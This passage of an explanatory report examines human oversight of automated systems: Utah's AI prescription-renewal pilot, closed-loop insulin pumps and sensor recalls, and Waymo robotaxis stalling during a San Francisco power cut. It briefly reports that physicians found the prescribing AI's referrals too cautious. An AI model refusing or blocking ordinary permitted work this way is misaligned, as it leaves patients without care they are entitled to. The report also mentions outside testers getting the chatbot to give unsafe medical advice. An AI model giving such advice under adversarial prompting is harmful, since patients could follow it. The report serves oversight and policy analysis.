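The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognised only half, the limit for 250 cases would double to 2.4%. The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have found some of its referrals too cautious. This would spare some patients an unnecessary appointment, but some of the 250 cases would then come from an earlier, more cautious version.

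Requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medications is an improvement because it stops a long run of easy cases, such as vitamin D renewals, from qualifying the AI to renew blood thinners. If the new groups match the nine classes in the original drug list, it would take 2,250 prescriptions for all nine to reach phase two. Within each group, however, the limit is still 1.2%, and one or two common drugs could account for most of the 250 cases.

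Phase two would add evidence much faster because doctors would review 1,000 more patients. Phase three would be slow to reveal rare problems. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and makes five serious errors. A random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time, and a 5% sample would miss them about 77% of the time. The state would then depend largely on complaints from patients and pharmacists.

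### The licensing board's objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, although Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. They also argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. Without that decision, they warned, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

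The state refused the next day. Officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one. This is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't answer the objection to later phases, in which nobody will review a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The American College of Physicians made that objection and added that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently.

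Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash, a clinician works out whether the drug caused it. But many patients have no such conversation when they renew. In its memorandum, the office describes practices where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests, paying little attention to recent test results or changes in each patient's health. It concedes that there is a lack of good national data on how thorough these reviews are.

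That missing figure is central to the dispute, because the board compares the AI with a careful doctor and the state compares it with a hurried one. Oskowitz went further, calling the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor" (Becker's Hospital Review), but nobody has published a comparison that could support this. An independent reviewer could make one by grading samples of Doctronic's renewals and ordinary renewals from Utah clinics, without knowing which were which.

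In response to concerns from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the office removed two drugs from the list, flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, which treats headaches. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, have recent lab results on file and see a physician after about 90 days. According to the same memorandum, the original list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The proposed lab requirement suggests that this was not quite true, and that the first round of vetting missed something the boards noticed.

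The state and the board have since formed a working group on AI. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), third-party evaluators will also oversee the state's expanded testing program.

### Who answers for a mistake

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticised the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system and there were no plans at the time for an independent evaluation. She also worried about preventive care, because doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see a patient and check for other problems. The agreement partly addresses this concern by limiting how many times the AI can renew a drug before the patient has to see a clinician, in person or by video.

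The office largely accepted Mello's point about liability. It found a clause in Doctronic's terms stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either insure against AI errors or have the funds to cover them. The state also lists Mello as an adviser on healthcare AI.

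Naming a licensed physician on every AI renewal is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. The office says this puts an accountable practitioner behind each one. But under the original agreement, the state won't enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against doctors merely because their names are on renewals, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. In phase three, the named doctor may never have seen the case, so the name wouldn't show that anyone had checked the prescription. Injured patients could still sue, which gives the company a reason to be careful.

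### The security test

In early 2026, outside testers reported they had got Doctronic's chatbot to give unsafe medical advice. Matt Pavelle, the company's other co-founder, told MedCity News that text from a chatbot can't authorise a prescription. He said the testers had used a different version, and that the Utah system can only renew drugs a patient already takes, from a fixed list, with doses checked against outside databases. The testing company's founder replied that his organisation could neither prove nor disprove that another version existed.

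The state reached a similar conclusion. In its status update, the office accepted that the test had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but judged that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely. It also noted that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

Pavelle's reply is strong if he has described the system's permissions accurately. An AI that can only repeat an existing prescription can do much less damage than one that can write any prescription, whatever someone persuades it to say. Its bad advice could still hurt a patient who followed it. The state's reference to "typical users" also leaves out attackers, whom a security test is meant to represent. During phase one a doctor would probably notice a strange request, but that protection disappears when renewals start going directly to the pharmacy.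 A published test of the Utah version, ideally before phase two, would be more convincing than the company's assurances.

### The argument from access

Doctronic and the state both argue that delay is dangerous too. The office's memorandum cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed, at a cost to the health system of $100 billion to $300 billion. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. When the state announced its new pilots in October 2026, an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, said up to 40% of today's providers are expected to retire by 2035, KPCW reported.

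The shortage is real, but faster renewals could prevent far fewer than 125,000 deaths. People stop taking drugs because they forget, feel better, dislike the side effects or can't pay. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, but his examples include being unable to afford the medicine, which faster renewals wouldn't fix. The pilot helps only people whose prescription has run out and whose drug is on the list.

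Some of those people can already get an emergency refill from a pharmacist. Utah pharmacists can dispense one without asking the prescriber, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, if the drug isn't a controlled substance. The office cites this rule to show that renewals based on limited information are already accepted practice. But the rule also reduces the AI's benefit, because a patient who runs out on a Friday night may be able to get a refill without it.

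So far, the evidence of benefit consists of anecdotes about the system's round-the-clock availability, support for several languages and immediate answers. About three months in, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measures for later phases. Putting safety first makes sense, but it means the state may have to decide whether to remove the doctor's approval before it knows how much patients gain from the service. The doctor's approval also takes time, so the full gain in speed would appear only after the state removed it.

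### Gradual widening of scope

Mello also warned that once people accept a system, its maker can change it substantially without the scrutiny it faced at the start. TechTarget quotes her comparing the pilot to "the proverbial camel's nose in the tent".

Doctronic hopes to expand the program. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company excluded injectable drugs for safety reasons, but would like to add diabetes and weight-loss injections once it has shown that the system is safe and effective. The company has also talked to regulators in Arizona. An injection for diabetes can carry different risks from a statin, so a good record with statins would be little evidence that the injection is safe to add, even if one more drug might look like a small change to a list of about 190. Counting cases separately for each group of medications protects against expanding on the basis of results from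 different drugs, as long as the state puts new drugs into new groups.

The state has widened the scope more than the company has. In October 2026 it announced three more clinical pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises. August AI will renew prescriptions, much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will create exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's AI can go beyond renewals by diagnosing acne from photographs and prescribing a treatment the patient has never used.

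These pilots are looser than Doctronic's in some ways but stricter in others. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Nolla's AI can prescribe only eight creams and gels. The office also requires companies in its diagnosis-and-treatment pilots to report any severe adverse event within 24 hours and immediately resume full human review. Doctronic's original agreement has no such automatic fallback, though the state can end the pilot at any time.

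Nolla's AI, however, will start acting alone sooner. A physician will approve prescriptions for only the first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then check at least 10% each month. By the rule of three, 100 cases without a serious error would be compatible with a true serious-error rate of up to 3%. That rate may be tolerable for an acne cream, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

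## Insulin pumps that set the dose themselves

Automated insulin pumps change a patient's dose many times an hour, even at night, without anyone approving the changes, whereas Utah's AI can only repeat a prescription that a doctor has already written. The pumps are an ordinary treatment for type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the cells. Too much insulin can make glucose fall so low that the person has a seizure or loses consciousness. Too little lets glucose rise and acids called ketones build up, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency.

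### How the loop works

The pump is part of a closed loop, a system that measures glucose, adjusts insulin and measures again without waiting for a person. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every one to five minutes and sends the reading to an algorithm on the pump or a phone. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, so its readings lag slightly behind blood glucose. *Technological Advances and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices* gives an average error of 8.9% and a lag of about two minutes for Abbott's Libre 3, and 8.2% and 3.5 minutes for the Dexcom G7.

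The algorithm then predicts where glucose is heading, and the pump adjusts the dose. According to the FDA, Control-IQ+, the software in pumps from the American company Tandem, raises, lowers or suspends basal insulin, a slow background supply, based on current and predicted glucose levels. It can also give a correction bolus, a larger single dose, when glucose is too high. The manufacturer and the patient's clinic set limits on how much the pump may give. The cycle repeats when the next reading arrives a few minutes later.

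The system takes a glucose reading every five minutes and makes 288 dosing decisions a day. No patient could approve them all, so the patient supervises the system (a "human on the loop") but is asleep for about a third of the time.

Most of these systems are hybrids, in which the user must still enter each meal because insulin given after glucose starts to rise works too late. Users also replace the sensor and the infusion set (the tube that carries insulin under the skin), answer alarms, and prick a finger to test their blood when a reading doesn't match how they feel. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a report on one child, found that the caregiver's work had shifted from giving insulin to supervising the system.

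Some newer systems need no meal entries. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used one. Their blood sugar was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system, compared with 37.7% on conventional treatment. The only episode of severe low blood sugar during the automated period happened while the algorithm wasn't running.

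### What patients gain

The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials in type 1 diabetes. People using Control-IQ spent 11.75 percentage points more time in range than people on standard treatment (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 14.0), or nearly three extra hours a day. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten trials with 786 people and found a gain of 22 percentage points in time in range, or more than five hours a day.

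The effect on low glucose is less consistent. The Control-IQ trials found no significant reduction in daytime lows. But *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a six-month trial with 252 people, found a large reduction in lows among the 142 participants whose average glucose was already fairly well controlled. In that group, those using a loop spent about 70 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. Some people in the comparison group had no continuous sensor, so part of the benefit may have come from seeing the readings.

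Severe lows, in which the person needs someone else's help, are too rare for trials of this size to show whether loops make them more or less common. The same trial reported 1.82 of them per 100 patient-years with the loop, or about one episode in total. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of trials in children, describes a trial with four severe lows in the loop group and three in the control group. No trial in the review found that loops increased the time children spent low. When children developed ketoacidosis, investigators blamed a failed infusion set or a failure to use the device as directed, never the algorithm. In one group of very young children, though, 60% of those using a loop had an adverse event of some kind, compared with 32% on standard care.

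For most patients, then, the loop is better than dosing by hand. The trials provide much less evidence about what happens when a sensor is badly wrong, because few participants would have worn a defective one.

### A false low reading

A closed-loop pump doses insulin to bring the sensor's reading to a target, so an inaccurate reading keeps the patient's true glucose off target. If a sensor always reads 80 mg/dL too low and the loop aims for 110, the pump will withhold insulin until the reading settles at 110, when the patient's true glucose is 190. The display will show 110 while the patient spends the whole day slightly above the target range.

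This error limits itself, because the reading still rises when glucose rises. A reading that stays low even as glucose rises is far more dangerous. In a hypothetical example, the sensor sticks at 70 mg/dL at midnight and the pump suspends insulin. The patient normally needs 1 unit an hour to keep glucose steady overnight. Each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, evenly over four hours.

| Time | Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Insulin withheld so far | True glucose (mg/dL) |
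|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 70 | 0 units | 150 |
| 2 am | 70 | 2 units | 175 |
| 4 am | 70 | 4 units | 250 |
| 6 am | 70 | 6 units | 350 |
| 8 am | 70 | 8 units | 450 |

Glucose changes little in the first two hours because insulin from before midnight is still working. It then rises by 50 mg/dL an hour. The last figures are probably too high, because a real patient's kidneys would remove some of the glucose, but ketones would also be building up. Pumps use only fast-acting insulin, so a patient whose pump has stopped has no long-acting dose to fall back on.

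The alarm makes matters worse because it warns of low glucose, and a user who trusts it will eat sugar. One patient quoted in *Contemporary Diabetes Technology and the Patient Experience* kept getting "urgently low" alerts but didn't feel low, and a finger prick showed her glucose was 400. She avoided harm because she doubted the alerts, which someone who is asleep, very young or used to accurate readings is less likely to do.

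Milder false lows happen even when the sensor works properly. Lying on a sensor can temporarily lower its reading, which doctors call a compression low. *Caregiver Burden* describes a child whose pump cut or suspended insulin in response to these false lows. High glucose often followed, and adults sometimes had to step in to bring it down.

### Why an alarm can come too late

An insulin pump works slowly compared with the relays that protect a power grid, which act within milliseconds, but its mistakes can still be hard to correct because injected insulin also acts slowly. The fast-acting kind usually starts to lower glucose after about 15 minutes, has its strongest effect after an hour or two, and keeps working for several hours.

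Suppose the patient in the example wakes at 6 am, finds from a finger prick that their true glucose is 350, and restarts the pump at its normal rate. Glucose will still rise to 450 by 10 am, because the patient is missing insulin that the pump should have delivered between 2 and 6 am. Bringing it back to 150 takes 6 extra units. A dose based only on the finger prick would be 4 units, which is 2 too few.

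Even with the right dose, glucose would still be about 320 after one hour and 275 after two, and would reach 150 only after four. The user may be tempted to inject again in the meantime, but a second dose of 6 units at 8 am would cause a severe low later that morning, just as the first seemed to be working. Unless the user also disconnects the faulty sensor or switches off the automation, the pump will keep withholding insulin.

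Errors are even harder to correct when the sensor reads falsely high and the pump gives too much insulin. Nobody can remove insulin from the body, so the patient has to eat or drink sugar, or get an injection of a hormone that raises glucose, until the overdose wears off. The FDA also warned of this danger in an earlier recall of some Libre 3 sensors that could read falsely high. Drugs can cause the same error. *Interference of Intravenous Acetaminophen with Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* describes a seven-year-old boy on an automated pump whose sensor misread badly after doctors gave him the painkiller through a drip following surgery. The operating conditions for sensors like his cover the patient's other medicines, and a hospital can easily breach them.

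### The Libre 3 recall

On November 24, 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. The problem came from one of several production lines, which had supplied about 3 million sensors to the United States. Abbott estimated that about half of those had already been used or had expired. Not all of the line's sensors were faulty, but this one line caused failures in many countries.

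Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all in other countries. By January 7, 2026, the total had risen to 860 serious injuries, and the number of deaths was still seven, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The agency put the recall in its most serious class. The reports link the injuries to the sensors but do not prove that the sensors caused all of them.

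Neither notice gives the number of injured people who used automated pumps. The FDA describes the danger as wrong treatment decisions, such as eating too many carbohydrates or skipping or delaying insulin, which suggests people were dosing by hand. But it also tells users with a connected insulin device where to find the sensor's serial number, so it clearly expected some sensor users to have such a device. France's medicines regulator, ANSM, says patients used the recalled sensors either with a phone app or in a loop with the YpsoPump, a Swiss pump controlled by CamAPS FX software.

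The best evidence that the loop contributed comes from New Zealand. Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, a notice to medical practices, reports severe events, including admissions to intensive care with ketoacidosis. It explains that a falsely low reading can make the YpsoPump reduce insulin while the patient's glucose and ketones become very high. Diabetes New Zealand lists the Libre 3 Plus as publicly funded for use with an insulin pump, and other sensors as funded for use on their own, so many of the New Zealanders with faulty sensors were probably using a loop. The loop probably contributed to the intensive care cases, but this is unproven because Pinnacle Health doesn't say whether those patients were using one.

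In the best-documented individual case, a person made the treatment decision. Davonte Ford is suing Abbott over the death of his father, Michael. The suit says the glucose sensor showed about 68 mg/dL when paramedics measured 551 (Hoodline, 2026). In an NBC News report summarised by Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, the son says he trusted the device and gave his father fast-acting carbohydrates. Abbott issued its warning eight days later. The sensor came from a recalled lot, but Abbott hadn't listed its serial number, and Abbott's count of deaths does not include Michael Ford. These are allegations, but they show that a human in the loop is little protection when the human and the machine rely on the same false reading.

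Abbott's two accounts of how it found the fault also differ. In its public announcement, Abbott said it found the fault through internal testing. In its letter to pharmacies, *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025), it said it learned of the problem from users who had reported false lows. Both could be true if the reports prompted the tests, in which case patients were the first to detect a fault that the factory's checks had missed.

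Warning people was difficult too. Medsafe, New Zealand's regulator, told health professionals in *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025) that they needn't contact patients, because everyone would have received a message in the app. Pinnacle Health later reported that some users had apparently not received or understood the warnings, and that suppliers had probably sent out some affected sensors after the recall. Health services ended up contacting about 1,800 users directly. Chris James, who leads Medsafe and has three people on his device team, has since asked how many people dismiss such alerts without reading them, as McBeth (2026) reports in *Connected devices lead Medsafe to rethink safety alerts*.

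### Dose limits and fallbacks

A limit on the dose is the simplest protection against a falsely high sensor reading. The same invented patient has a true glucose of 120 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 220. The algorithm would calculate a dose of 2.2 units to bring the reading down to 110. That dose would lower the true glucose to about 10 mg/dL, which could be fatal, while the display showed a healthy 110. If the pump could give only 1 extra unit, the true glucose would fall only to 70, the bottom of the target range.

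The limit has to cover several hours, because a pump that could give another unit an hour later would still cause severely low glucose. But a strict limit also slows treatment when glucose really is high. If the same patient's glucose really were 310, they would need 4 units and would have to enter 3 of them by hand.

These limits don't protect against a falsely low glucose reading, because the pump can still stop insulin completely. One possible safeguard is to limit how long it can do so. If the pump in the overnight example had to resume its normal rate after two hours, glucose would level off at about 250 instead of reaching 450 by breakfast. But the pump would also resume when the low was real. Clinicians at a meeting summarised by T1D Exchange (2025) worried about long suspensions in very young children, and the summary suggests testing for ketones the morning after one.

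Stopping is a reasonable fallback for many machines, such as a surgical robot that detects a fault, but an insulin pump that stops begins to harm its user within hours. In November 2026 Tandem recalled some of its Mobi pumps because they falsely detected blockages. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the pump then suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts it. By October 28, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths from this feature, which was meant to protect patients. That is more injuries than in the Libre 3 recall, though we can't tell from the counts alone which device was riskier.

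If the pump still works, a better fallback is to return to a fixed rate. The FDA records that Tandem told some users to turn off Control-IQ+ because of a software defect. Their pumps could then follow preprogrammed rates without automatic adjustments. The record lists 85 units. The defect appears to be one described by itsrecalled, a site that republishes recall notices. When the sensor lost its connection while glucose was high, the software misjudged the trend across the gap and could give too much or too little insulin. *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describes another defect, which could trigger an unexpected correction bolus. A fixed rate avoids dosing errors caused by false readings, though it doesn't adjust for meals or exercise.

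When the pump itself fails, the user has to take over. For a separate Mobi fault, in which the software wrongly detects a motor failure, the FDA tells users to switch to the backup method their doctor has recommended. This works for an adult who wakes up and has insulin and a syringe within reach.

### Wireless access to the pump

On June 27, 2019, the FDA warned that someone nearby could take control of certain older Medtronic insulin pumps. Medtronic recalled the MiniMed 508 and several Paradigm models, which the FDA listed in *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019). These pumps used a radio link to communicate with glucose meters, remote controls and other accessories. According to the FDA's recall record, an unauthorised person could use the link to change a pump's settings and control insulin delivery. The record lists the cause as the device's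 design.

Medtronic couldn't fix the pumps with a software update, so the FDA advised patients to switch to other models. About 4,000 Americans may have been affected, according to the American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019). Medtronic also recalled remote controllers for the same pump families and widened that recall in October 2021, as the FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Remote Controllers Used with Paradigm and 508 MiniMed Insulin Pumps* describes.

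*FDA issues warning* (2019), from the endocrinologists' association AACE, reports that at the time of the 2019 warning the FDA knew of no confirmed case in which the weakness had harmed a patient. This doesn't prove that no one was harmed, because a malicious overdose could easily pass for a user's mistake. A mass attack is implausible, since an attacker had to be close to the victim and could reach only one pump at a time.

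Since March 2023, American law has required a company seeking FDA authorisation for a device with software that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, including a way for outsiders to report them. The company must also design the device to be reasonably secure, provide updates after the sale, and list its software components, so that hospitals and regulators can tell which products are affected when a component turns out to be vulnerable. A pump that nobody could update, like those Medtronic recalled, would have trouble meeting these rules. The requirements don't apply to devices authorised before March 2023 unless the maker changes them enough to need a new review, so older equipment can stay in use without meeting them.

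Dose limits can also contain an attack, as long as the intruder can't change them. The intruder in the Medtronic case could change the pump's settings, so a limit stored there would have offered little protection. A maximum fixed in the pump's hardware or software would be safer, particularly when a phone app calculates the dose, because someone who took over the phone still couldn't order a dose above that maximum. They could still withhold insulin, which an upper limit can't prevent. A secure connection also wouldn't have helped the people wearing faulty Libre 3 sensors, because encryption protects a reading from tampering but doesn't correct a wrong one.

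## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut

When an insulin pump fails, its user takes over, but a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel. When it needs help, it contacts a remote worker, who also helps many other cars. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's remote workers couldn't keep up because so many of its taxis needed help at about the same time. Taxis waited in intersections, and some blocked buses, firefighters and an ambulance.

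### The evening of December 20

A substation fire caused the power cut, which affected about a third of the city. The table combines three accounts: Waymo's filing with the state's utilities regulator (2026); the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026); and a San Francisco Chronicle report that Mass Transit reprinted as *CA* (2026).

| Time | Event |
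|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 5 pm | Requests for remote help rise well above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire on Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about that car |
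| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher who called Waymo about the same car is still on hold |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. But the city's records show that dispatchers started calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at about 3 pm, which suggests that problems began before 5 pm. By 8 pm they had made 31 calls and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes.

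Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once. Most reports of stuck cars reached the city between 6 and 8 pm. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many others. Seven of the incidents involved blocked public transport, and one of the blocked public transport vehicles was 41 minutes late.

The city concedes that it can't easily separate the effect of the taxis from that of the power cut, which jammed the roads and raised emergency calls by about 40%. Its filing also doesn't state the condition of the patient waiting for the ambulance, so the harm from that delay is unknown.

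### Seven thousand crossings and 1,593 stops

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. This puts a human in the loop for that one decision, although the car otherwise drives itself. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

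Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, they also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. A hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrongly describes these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area during those hours, so the average was just under two stops per car. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of cars that stopped.

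The two figures don't give a failure rate either. Some stops happened in ordinary traffic, away from any dark signal. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, so some of the 7,000 successful crossings may have followed a long wait. People had to retrieve cars in 63 cases, which leaves 1,530 stops after which the car drove on. If all of those had been at dark signals, at most about 22% of the crossings would have followed a wait of two minutes or more. The true share must be lower, but the published figures don't show by how much.

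### Why the requests piled up

At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the cars made more requests as the power cut continued into the evening because they met more dark signals. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At the time of the power cut it had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Even if all 70 assistants had been working, each would have covered about 36 cars. Waymo declined to tell the hearing its actual ratio of remote workers to cars.

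Such a team can quickly fall behind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it can clear 60 requests an hour and normally receives 20. If a power cut raises requests to 300 an hour, the team is 240 requests behind after one hour.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Requests per hour | Cleared per hour | Waiting after one hour | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 20 | 60 | 0 | Almost none |
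| Power cut | 300 | 60 | 240 | 4 hours |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 300 | 120 | 180 | 1.5 hours |
| Power cut, cars ask a tenth as often | 30 | 60 | 0 | Almost none |

A car that sent a request just 10 minutes into the power cut would wait 40 minutes. If requests fell back to 20 after the first hour, the original team would still need six hours to clear the queue. A real queue would eventually grow more slowly, because a waiting car makes no new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be stopped in the road.

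This team looks overstaffed on an ordinary evening. If the 20 requests an hour came from unrelated problems, such as a badly parked van in one street and roadworks in another, there would practically never be more than 60 in an hour. But a power cut is a common-cause failure, in which one event affects the whole fleet, so hundreds of cars can need help at once. A company that sizes its team for independent faults will then have too few people.

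A larger fleet can make this worse. Suppose the invented fleet becomes four times as large and normally makes 80 requests an hour. Unrelated problems average out more in a larger fleet, so a team only twice the original size, clearing 120 requests an hour, would almost always keep up. But the same power cut would now produce 1,200 requests an hour, which is ten times what the team could handle, compared with five times for the original fleet. Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation.

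The power cut also weakened the other fallbacks. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed its answers on the first responder hotline too. Some of its facilities had lost power. The fire department, which had to move some of the cars, received 58% more calls than on an average day. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some taxis were blocking others. A remote worker who handles each car separately may release one that still can't move because another is in front of it.

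### More people or fewer questions

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check.

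The queueing example supports Riggs, because doubling the staff barely helps while cutting the number of questions solves the problem. But the check presumably exists because some crossings are dangerous, and a blackout makes them harder, with jammed junctions and police directing traffic by hand. Waymo's filing does not include how often a remote worker tells a car to wait, so nobody outside the company can judge how much safety the check provides.

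Waymo could also have suspended the service sooner. It knew from noon that some traffic signals were dark, and at about 3 pm it began returning cars to its depot because of the outages at its facilities. It told the March hearing that the utility had been too optimistic about when power would return. That is a fair explanation for waiting, but a company whose fallback can fail within minutes shouldn't rely on the most optimistic estimate.

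The overload is also a security risk, because someone who disabled enough traffic lights could have stopped many of the cars without hacking any of them.

### The crash record

Waymo's main evidence of safety is a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. The latest version of its Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026.

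| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo takes its own crashes from federally required reports and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance.

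Waymo does this analysis itself, but outside work broadly supports it. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The advantage in San Francisco was only 35%, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher. These city figures are imprecise because the study found only 64 driverless Waymo crashes in total, and Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure is based on about 555,000 miles.

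Injury figures may make driverless cars look safer than they are, because many of the cars are empty when they crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car, or 44% if the driverless car was occupied, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity.

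If Waymo's injury rate rose in line with Jang's figure for occupied cars, it would be about 1.04 per million miles. Removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower the human rate to about 2.56. With both changes, Waymo's rate would still be 59% lower. This estimate is rough because Jang's sample is older and includes other companies, but the difference is too large for either objection to explain.

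The evidence on deaths is much weaker because fatal crashes are rare. City Journal found that Waymo and drivers in New York had about the same fatal crash rate, but there was too little data to detect a difference. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) argues that it is still unknown whether autonomous vehicles are safer overall. In The Argument's reply, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy Lee says Waymo isn't withholding any obvious crash data, but agrees that outsiders should do more of the analysis.

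On ordinary city streets, Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average human driver, and hundreds of avoided injury crashes would outweigh a rare evening like December 20. But a crash rate doesn't include the harm to a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a taxi. It is also an average over normal days, and the city's main worry is a disaster such as an earthquake, when many more people would need ambulances and fire engines at once. Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle such a disaster. Waymo told the state regulator that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the regulator's new rules needed to address, which is hard to accept after a Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

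### What changed in 2026

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. A manager told Wang (2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*) that the company can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need not contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. In a large power cut, the cars will therefore act with less human supervision than before. This should prevent the queue of requests, provided the cars judge the crossings well, but it doesn't help with problems other than dark signals.

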